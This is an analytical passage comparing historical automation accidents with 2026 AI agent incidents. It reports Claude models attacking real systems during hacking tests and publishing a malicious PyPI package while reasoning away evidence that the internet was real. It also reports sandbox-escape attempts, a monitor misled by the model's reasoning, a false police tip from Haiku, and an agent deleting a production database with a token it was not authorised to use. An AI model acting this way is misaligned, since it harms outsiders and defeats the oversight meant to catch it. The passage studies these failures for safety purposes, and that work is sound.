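In July, Anthropic called the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The argument was reasonable on its face, since the exercise required Claude to attack something, nobody had told it which systems were off limits, and it had been given false information about the internet. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped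 once it realised its target was real, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Nobody had caught any of this as it happened, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

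### A fourth case and a revised explanation

Anthropic's account had already changed by 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour. Anthropic published its detailed analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September.

The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the fourth case in this set while assembling records for METR, the independent evaluator that had also examined OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found no other case as severe, though it may have missed some because it relied on the model under investigation.

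The September report called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. In these cases, Claude disregarded or misread signs that it was on the real internet. Recklessness means continuing a task even when that could cause harm.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July reasoning. Claude had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated, and from this Anthropic had concluded that Claude believed it. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from those statements alone.

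### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic was most concerned about the Mythos 5 case and published the transcript. The model took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at about the 30th, and within another 40 it had settled on a plan to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package.

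| Evidence that the internet was real | How the model interpreted it | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI's registration page had protection against bots | It wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", then decided the internet was probably simulated | Kept trying to register |
| The security certificates were genuine | It did not recognise the organisations that issued them and took this as a sign of staging | Carried on |
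| The systems' clocks said 2026 | It took the date as proof that the environment was staged | Carried on |
| Services asked for a phone number and payment | It speculated that the simulation might offer text messages and pretend payments | Looked for money, failed, and eventually got an account another way |
| Fifteen outside computers installed the package | It treated them as scripted actors in the exercise | Used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database |

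The incident in the first row is the most troubling. The model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it reasoned away this objection before its next action. It never systematically tested whether its internet access was real. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session ended while the model was preparing another.

Some of the confusion is understandable, since hacking exercises often include realistic details and the current date may well seem odd to a model trained on older data. But Mythos 5 treated almost everything as confirmation that it was in an exercise, including evidence that it was not. The Vincennes coordinator may have done something similar when he rejected altitude readings that did not fit an attack.

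Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence as real by showing separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. The model could therefore usually tell the difference, but rarely did so after it had committed to the task.

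### What the model wrote and what it did

Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript, sometimes with changes, to see what affected the model's behaviour. In one set of replays, researchers stopped at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and to nearly zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

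In a second experiment, researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs.

This result was the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Claude had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, making it doubt the simulation should have made it attack less often. Claude expressed doubts in its writing, but they had no clear effect on its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet changed what it did. After reading that statement, Claude never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

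Researchers could also get the model to stop by reminding it to touch only the systems named in its task, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already seen.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note. The effect was modest, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less certain than it sounded. These tools can produce false explanations, so this evidence can't establish whether the model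 was deceiving itself or had made a bad inference.

The internal research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July. But when researchers replayed the run from the point where it stopped, for up to 10 actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it admitted every time that it had none. Further signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour, whereas a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. A clear statement of what it was allowed to do would therefore have helped more than further evidence that the company was real.

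Anthropic tested an existing monitor, itself a Claude model, on the transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

Anthropic still trusts models' written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It now checks them against the model's behaviour.

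### Rerunning the scenarios

Anthropic could not tell from a handful of transcripts how often a model behaves this way, so it built new tests in simulated environments. Another AI model, acting as an automated auditor, played the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the first scenario, the model being tested could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It reported the results "out of 150 runs", presumably for each model.

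The second scenario consisted of ordinary programming and data tasks, unrelated to hacking, that a model could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (other tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
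| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasised. But in the hacking exercise they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, older models from the families involved in two of the real incidents. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in its text as the model most likely to try to get out of the sandbox, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

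A third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can lead to break-ins, as OpenAI's experience also suggested.

The percentages are poor estimates of how often Claude would do harm in everyday use, because the auditor was trying to provoke it, other AI models graded the results, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks. Every time a model did something severely harmful, it had first written that the situation was fake in some way, and it was right. Even with better grading, a test of this kind can't fully separate a model that ignores real harm from one that correctly spots a simulation. The comparison between models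 is more informative, since all of them faced the same difficulty.

### The test or the model?

Press coverage of the September report still tended to favour the first explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the cause as a misconfiguration and not "a model deciding to break out". The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what Claude did there.

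The case for blaming the test is strong. None of the four intrusions would have happened if the connection had been closed. The set-up also had other faults, which mattered most for the early version of Opus 4.6. That model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but another configuration error stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system. The internal research model might also have quit if it had been able to. When researchers replayed its run with a penalty-free way to end a broken task, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

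Models behaved differently when researchers placed them at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. The replays covered only that one turn, so a model that held back might still have gone ahead later. Opus 5 was also not consistently careful, since it almost never held back at the equivalent point in the internal research model's run.

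A separate incident weakens the argument that a false statement about the internet was to blame. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations.

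The open connection meets the Australian safety board's definition of a contributing factor in all four of Anthropic's cases. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's disposition very likely meets it too, since other models given the same evidence usually chose differently. Whether Opus 4.6's disposition does is less clear, because the model might have harmed nobody if it had been able to quit.

Human decisions also played a part in the model's disposition. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early training tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it only if it accepted that a task was impossible. Staff worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but its results were within the range the company had seen before. Anthropic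 released it and now says that removing the tasks was a mistake.

In a later experiment, a copy of the model trained with more such tasks scored an average of about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model scored about 4.1. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It also suspects that models, when unsure, may assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

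Anthropic now asks testing partners to check that a sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution, and to run a live monitor that can end a test. It also wants them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. This small change is sensible because an instruction still applies when somebody has left a connection open, whereas a false claim leaves the model without guidance.

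### A false tip to the police

In September, Anthropic judged that the worst of this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. On 9 October it disclosed milder cases, some of them outside hacking tests, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions.

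Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

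Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions had a gap, since they did not rule out submitting forms. But inventing a witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, and a careful person would not have needed a specific rule against it. Neither of the main excuses from the hacking tests applies, because the internet access was intentional and the task was possible.

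The police said the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had also taken weeks or months to learn what its models had done in the intrusions. It has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### METR's independent investigation

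Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate all four intrusions, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

Two other METR publications from this period are easy to mistake for the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For now, the explanation of the four intrusions comes almost entirely from Anthropic, although outsiders can check its account of Mythos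 5 against the published transcript.

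## Failures that recur across the inquiries

Investigators in the seven cases looked at very different machines but often found similar failures. The table below shows which of six such failures were found in each case. A failure counts only if an inquiry found it, so commentators' inferences are excluded. The inquiries include the military, regulatory, safety-board and congressional reports, the companies' reviews of their own agents, and METR's work on OpenAI. Hawley's study of Patriot counts as commentary because the general who asked for it did not want another reconstruction of the shoot-downs. The Army board's view that the tactical director should have aborted the F/A-18 engagement is included, although it comes second-hand through Hawley.

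| Case | Misclassification outside the conditions designed for | Human backstop not equipped for the job | Authority to stop unclear or unused | Known precursor not acted on | Safeguard removed or missing | Power grew without a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Identification tools meant for the open ocean | Officer at the air-warfare console not fully qualified | – | – | No second check on air reports | – |
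| Patriot | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | Crew without the wider air picture or training on false alarms | Unused: director did not abort | IFF failures in exercises | Mode 1 codes not loaded | – |
| Knight | – | Monitoring tool slow and without alerts | Unclear: no guidance on disconnecting | Error emails; loss in 2011 | No check on orders leaving the router | – |
| Uber | No provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Too little done about complacency | Unused: operator looked up too late | Operators caught using phones | Volvo's emergency braking off | – |
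| 737 MAX | – | Pilots not told about MCAS | Unused: Lion Air 610 crew did not cut the power | Slow response in a 2012 simulator test | Sensor-disagreement alert not working | MCAS limit raised about fourfold |
| OpenAI | – | Leaders unaware of the message board | Unused in June, unclear later | Message boards seen in May and June | Reasoning monitors not running | – |
| Claude | Real systems treated as simulated | – | – | – | Internet connection left open | – |

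All seven cases had a missing or disabled safeguard. In six, the people meant to catch mistakes lacked the training, information or equipment to do so. Unheeded precursors and problems with authority each appear in five cases, misclassification in four, and unreviewed growth in power in one.

A missing safeguard is the least surprising recurring failure, since almost every accident lacks something that would have prevented it. Cases where people removed a safeguard they already had are more informative. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and Anthropic dropped some training tasks that taught Mythos 5 to respect limits, both for practical reasons.

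Misclassification tended to happen in settings the designers did not have in mind. Fogarty wrote in the Department of Defense's report that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for use in the open ocean. In the narrow Gulf, a ship's weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. The Claude entry is the least certain of the four because, although the models said their targets were simulated, Anthropic no longer treats this as proof that they believed it.

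The entries under authority cover two problems. Knight had never decided when its staff should disconnect the router. The Lion Air 610 pilots were allowed to cut the power to the trim motor but did not recognise that they needed to. Clearer rules would have helped Knight and probably OpenAI, but would have done little for the pilots or for an Uber operator who was not watching the road.

Organisations also missed precursors for different reasons. Nobody at Knight read the emails in time. Uber disciplined the operators it caught with phones but kept relying on one person in each car. Some employees at Boeing and OpenAI knew things that the managers in charge did not, so a better way of passing on warnings might have helped. It would not have helped the Army, which already knew about its IFF trouble. The Defense Science Board called the problem behind the friendly-fire incidents "not exactly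 a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

### Why some cells are empty

An empty cell may only mean that investigators did not look. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents by George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in Fogarty's 153-page report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

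Two warnings might have filled the precursor cell, but neither counts under the rule because Fogarty's inquiry did not take them up. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it, but he was recalling the argument decades later, when he knew what had happened. Government auditors also criticised the testing of Aegis, in which crews could work out roughly when a threat would come and from which direction. Their report came out three weeks after the shoot-down but drew on interviews from before it. The auditors did not have Jaffe's hindsight, but their criticism was less specific than his.

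Three of the empty cells for the Claude case do not indicate good practice. Nobody was watching most of the tests live, so there was no human backstop to equip or to use the authority to stop. Anthropic could not act on the intrusion in January because it did not learn of any of the intrusions until July.

Of the seven cases, only the 737 MAX has an entry for growth in power, and even there the inquiries disagreed about how much Boeing had reassessed. Knight and Patriot come close. Knight's 2005 change left Power Peg able to send orders indefinitely, and nobody retested it, but that change removed a limit, so it belongs with the missing safeguards. Hawley described how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode while assessments of its crews' work changed little. Counting both would make three cases, which is weak support for calling growth in power a pattern.

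Three cases have no entry for misclassification. Knight's router did not classify anything, and MCAS responded to a false measurement. OpenAI's agents often wrote, correctly, that they were exceeding their task, so recognizing the limits better would not have been enough to stop them.

### A human in control is not the whole remedy

Automation bias is central to the explanations of the Patriot shoot-downs, and SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board thought the system had too much autonomy. The bias was mostly reversed on the Vincennes, where people already made the decisions and believed one another over an accurate display.

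Advice to distrust the machine would therefore have suited only the Patriot crew. Both crews needed a second, independent source. The Vincennes crew could have used the altitude reading to correct the spoken report. The Patriot crew needed a data link or a radio call to correct the symbol on their screen. More human control helps only if the person has something reliable to check the machine's output against and enough time to do so.

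Both inquiries also suggested keeping harmless aircraft out of situations where a crew had to decide whether to fire. Fogarty wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, because a ship's crew would probably not see an aircraft at that height as a threat. The RAF Board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off. These measures would have worked whether a crew trusted its computer too much or too little.

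### What Army and Navy training explains

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared Patriot with Aegis to see how an organisation shapes its members' trust in a machine. Either system can label a track automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire unless a person stops it.

The Army and Navy used Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews trained with rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual also warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army had built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards people, and that either bias could end in disaster.

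This is a good explanation of which way each crew erred, and it is well supported for Patriot, because the RAF Board separately found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. The evidence for the Navy crew is much weaker. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shoot-down, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, but Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type.

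The manual's advice is also less cautious than the comparison implies. Under the manual, crews should assume a contact is an enemy if it does not give the correct IFF reply and time is short, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still fire at an airliner. The standing order to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy is better evidence of the effect of Navy doctrine in 1988, and that order had little to do with trust in computers.

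The two accidents also differed in more than training. The Vincennes was in a gunfight, while the crew that shot down the Tornado was waiting for ballistic missiles with much of its communications equipment still in transit. Training probably mattered in both cases, but comparing only two accidents cannot show how much.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Ding explains that this combination is hard to manage because an organisation can't fully have both central control and local decision-making. Tight coupling favours central control, because a small fault can spread quickly, but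 complexity favours decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment.

Several of the seven cases fit the description of a normal accident. Unusual air conditions over the Gulf may have carried a military aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) reply to the Vincennes just as an airliner took off late. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, its shootdown was also a normal accident, because, according to Ding, Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters could create "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist.

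Attempts to make things safer also went wrong in ways that fit the theory. According to Hawley, the standby rule for Patriot launchers contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. Each step seemed sensible on its own but interacted badly with something the people responsible had not considered.

The theory explains the precursors less well. Accidents that arise from unforeseeable interactions should not come with clear warnings, but inquiries found known precursors in five of the seven cases. A Boeing employee had asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks.

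Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test. It does not specify when they will happen, so any accident seems to confirm it and even a long safe record does not refute it. His idea of coupling is more useful, because engineers can loosen coupling without predicting the next fault. An automatic trading limit would have done this at Knight, and Boeing did it on the MAX when it restricted MCAS to one command at a time.

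### High-reliability organisations

Researchers who studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines were more hopeful. They found organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. They credited members' habits of deferring to whoever knew most, learning from small failures, and moving authority between the centre and the front line as the situation changed.

Knight, Uber and OpenAI did not fit this description. Knight did not apply the lesson of its 2011 loss to its other systems, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and warnings at OpenAI did not reach the leaders who needed them.

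The Vincennes is a harder test because it belonged to the same Navy that the researchers admired. One of them, Rochlin, examined the case in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990). On carriers, he had watched a single officer, the tactical action officer, combine reports from many sources into one picture of the battle. He argued that Aegis, the computer-directed missile system, had taken over the central role, making the officer one more source of information and leaving the captain mainly to decide whether to let the system fire.

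Rochlin supported his argument with the frigate Sides, whose crew he thought had judged the plane correctly "in precisely the same circumstances". But he acknowledged that Sides was a less attractive target and that its crew was under less pressure. He had also seen carrier crews only in training and exercises, never in combat. His criticism of the inquiry is stronger. He thought the Navy had concentrated on whether anyone was culpable, when it should have asked how the captain's information came to be so wrong. Fogarty did examine that question, though in less depth than Rochlin wanted, and recommended changes to the displays.

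Good working habits also have limits. A more expert Patriot crew would still have had no data link on the night the Tornado was shot down. The theory also treats experienced operators' freedom to bypass procedures as a strength, but Ding describes a case where it was a weakness. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions.

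Explaining an accident by the organisation's unreliability can also be circular, because it is easy to find poor communication after an accident and call the organisation unreliable. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had rated the organisation's reliability beforehand.

### Decisions made years earlier

Ding thinks both theories start too late, when people are already using the system. He puts more weight on how the US military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing controls, hides weaknesses that users would have noticed, and leaves known faults in place. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the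 concept stage.

One of his examples is an earlier Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the Patriot battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. They might have learned otherwise by talking to some crews.

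The argument also applies to the Vincennes. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed RCA's software specification in one meeting of a few hours, which is very little time to work out what a crew under attack would need to see. The argument applies to the 737 MAX as well, which Ding does not discuss. During design, Boeing assumed how pilots would react, and it never properly tested that assumption on airline pilots.

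This explanation fits the newer cases less well. Knight changed its own router software, so no distant contractor separated the programmers from the users. Uber's operators recorded unusual events as part of their job, the kind of regular feedback Ding recommends, but the software still did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At Anthropic, user feedback made things worse, because employees who used Mythos 5 preferred the version with less training in restraint. Users quickly notice when a model gives up too easily, but they are less likely to notice that a model might break into a stranger's server.

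Ding's example of a success is the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed it through repeated testing with users. When the surge in flights overloaded it, the team made several repairs within 12 hours, guided by people in the air operations centre. This is good evidence that close contact with users helps once a fault appears, but weaker evidence about preventing accidents. The case covers a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that the consequences of a mishap differed from those in his other cases.

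In most of the seven cases, somebody made an important mistake months or years before anyone was hurt, so investigators are right to look at how people designed and approved a system. But the remedy he proposes, closer contact between developers and users, would have prevented only some of those mistakes.

### Accidents without a matching set of successes

All seven cases are here because something went badly wrong and somebody investigated it in detail. The comparison has no matching group of organisations that ran similar machines without harm, so it can show how these failures lead to accidents, but not how often they do.

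Missing safeguards appear in all seven rows of the table, but none of the inquiries measured how many comparable organisations without accidents also lack an important safeguard. If only 10% do, the gap is ten times as common among the accidents, which would be strong evidence that it matters. If 95% do, the seven entries are almost no evidence. The theories have the same problem, since Ding tested his on three accidents and one success.

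Some of the evidence includes small comparisons. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on an order's total value that its London desk lacked. The Lion Air crew of 28 October landed safely with much the same fault that killed the next day's crew, although they had a third pilot to help. Anthropic's replays allowed a closer comparison because all three models had the same evidence. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back where Mythos 5 usually went ahead, so the difference must have come largely from the models themselves. Investigators of the older accidents could only approximate such replays in simulators, as Volvo did for the Tempe crash.

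## Which of these failures carry over to AI agents

A failure from the older inquiries carries over to AI agents if its cause is present where people use agents and someone has documented the same result there. Without the second condition, almost any failure would qualify, because it is easy to imagine cases such as a tired engineer approving a bad command.

The list of recurring failures is based partly on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't also be used to confirm it. The verdicts below rest on other incidents, experiments and records of everyday use.

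| Failure | Cause present with AI agents? | Same result documented? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias and complacency | Yes | Yes, in experiments | Carries over |
| Supervisors without the means to check | Yes | Yes, in small studies | Carries over |
| Unclear authority | Yes | Yes | Carries over |
| Misclassification from a fixed list | Not in the model itself | No | Does not carry over |
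| Misreading a situation | Yes | Yes | Carries over |
| Missing or disabled safeguard | Yes | Yes | Carries over |
| Precursor not acted on | Yes | Yes, on thinner evidence | Probably carries over |
| Power that grew without a new review | Yes | Not clearly | Open |

### People who approve and review agents' work

Many coding agents ask their users to approve commands before running them, much as a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode needed its operator's approval to fire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this arrangement. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured.

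Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Automation complacency could explain the decline, but so could tiredness. An automatic check built by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own databases. Anthropic's usage data show that real users approve 97% of such requests, but most requests are harmless and should be approved, so that rate alone proves little. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they check more carefully when the agent asks about something larger.

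*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. It notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider this a core weakness of human approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames the design of the agents. Developers mostly measure an agent by its speed and accuracy, and users end up approving whatever it needs to continue.

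However, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. It isn't clear that this way of supervising is worse.

Reviewing finished work is also hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

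Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while frequent users of agents did no better than others. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result fits Hawley's argument that Patriot crews needed enough expertise to disagree with their system.

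A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help reviewers with a better display. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant showed clear automation bias when ordering pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it even though the browser showed two.

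The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it suggests that clearer displays, which Crowe wanted after the loss of Flight 655, may not be enough.

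### Authority: the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated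 to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

The agent therefore could delete the database but was not authorized to. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its standing rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule it later quoted referred to commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, so a very literal reader could argue that the rule did not cover databases.

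When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an answer afterwards. Anthropic later withdrew conclusions it had drawn from Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so prevention had to come earlier. Four organisations had a chance:

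| Organisation | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token where the agent could not find it, and kept a recent backup with another provider |
| Railway | Delayed deletions or asked for confirmation, and issued tokens limited to one kind of operation |
| Cursor | Blocked the command or asked the user first |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to ask before deleting something it had not checked |

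Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off discussing the model's responsibility. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also noted that he emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model. His main complaint about Railway was that a single command could erase a volume and the backups stored on it without confirmation.

In its reply, Railway divided the blame. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the company's programming interface had treated the agent's command like any other authenticated request. But he acknowledged that deletions through the interface took effect at once, while deletions on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface and recovered the lost data. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*,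 interpreted the reply as accepting some responsibility.

Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed, although the page for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Railway presumably knows its own product better, but most of its narrower tokens limited only where the holder could act, not what the holder could do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses needs access to the live system, so even a narrower one might have let its holder delete the database.

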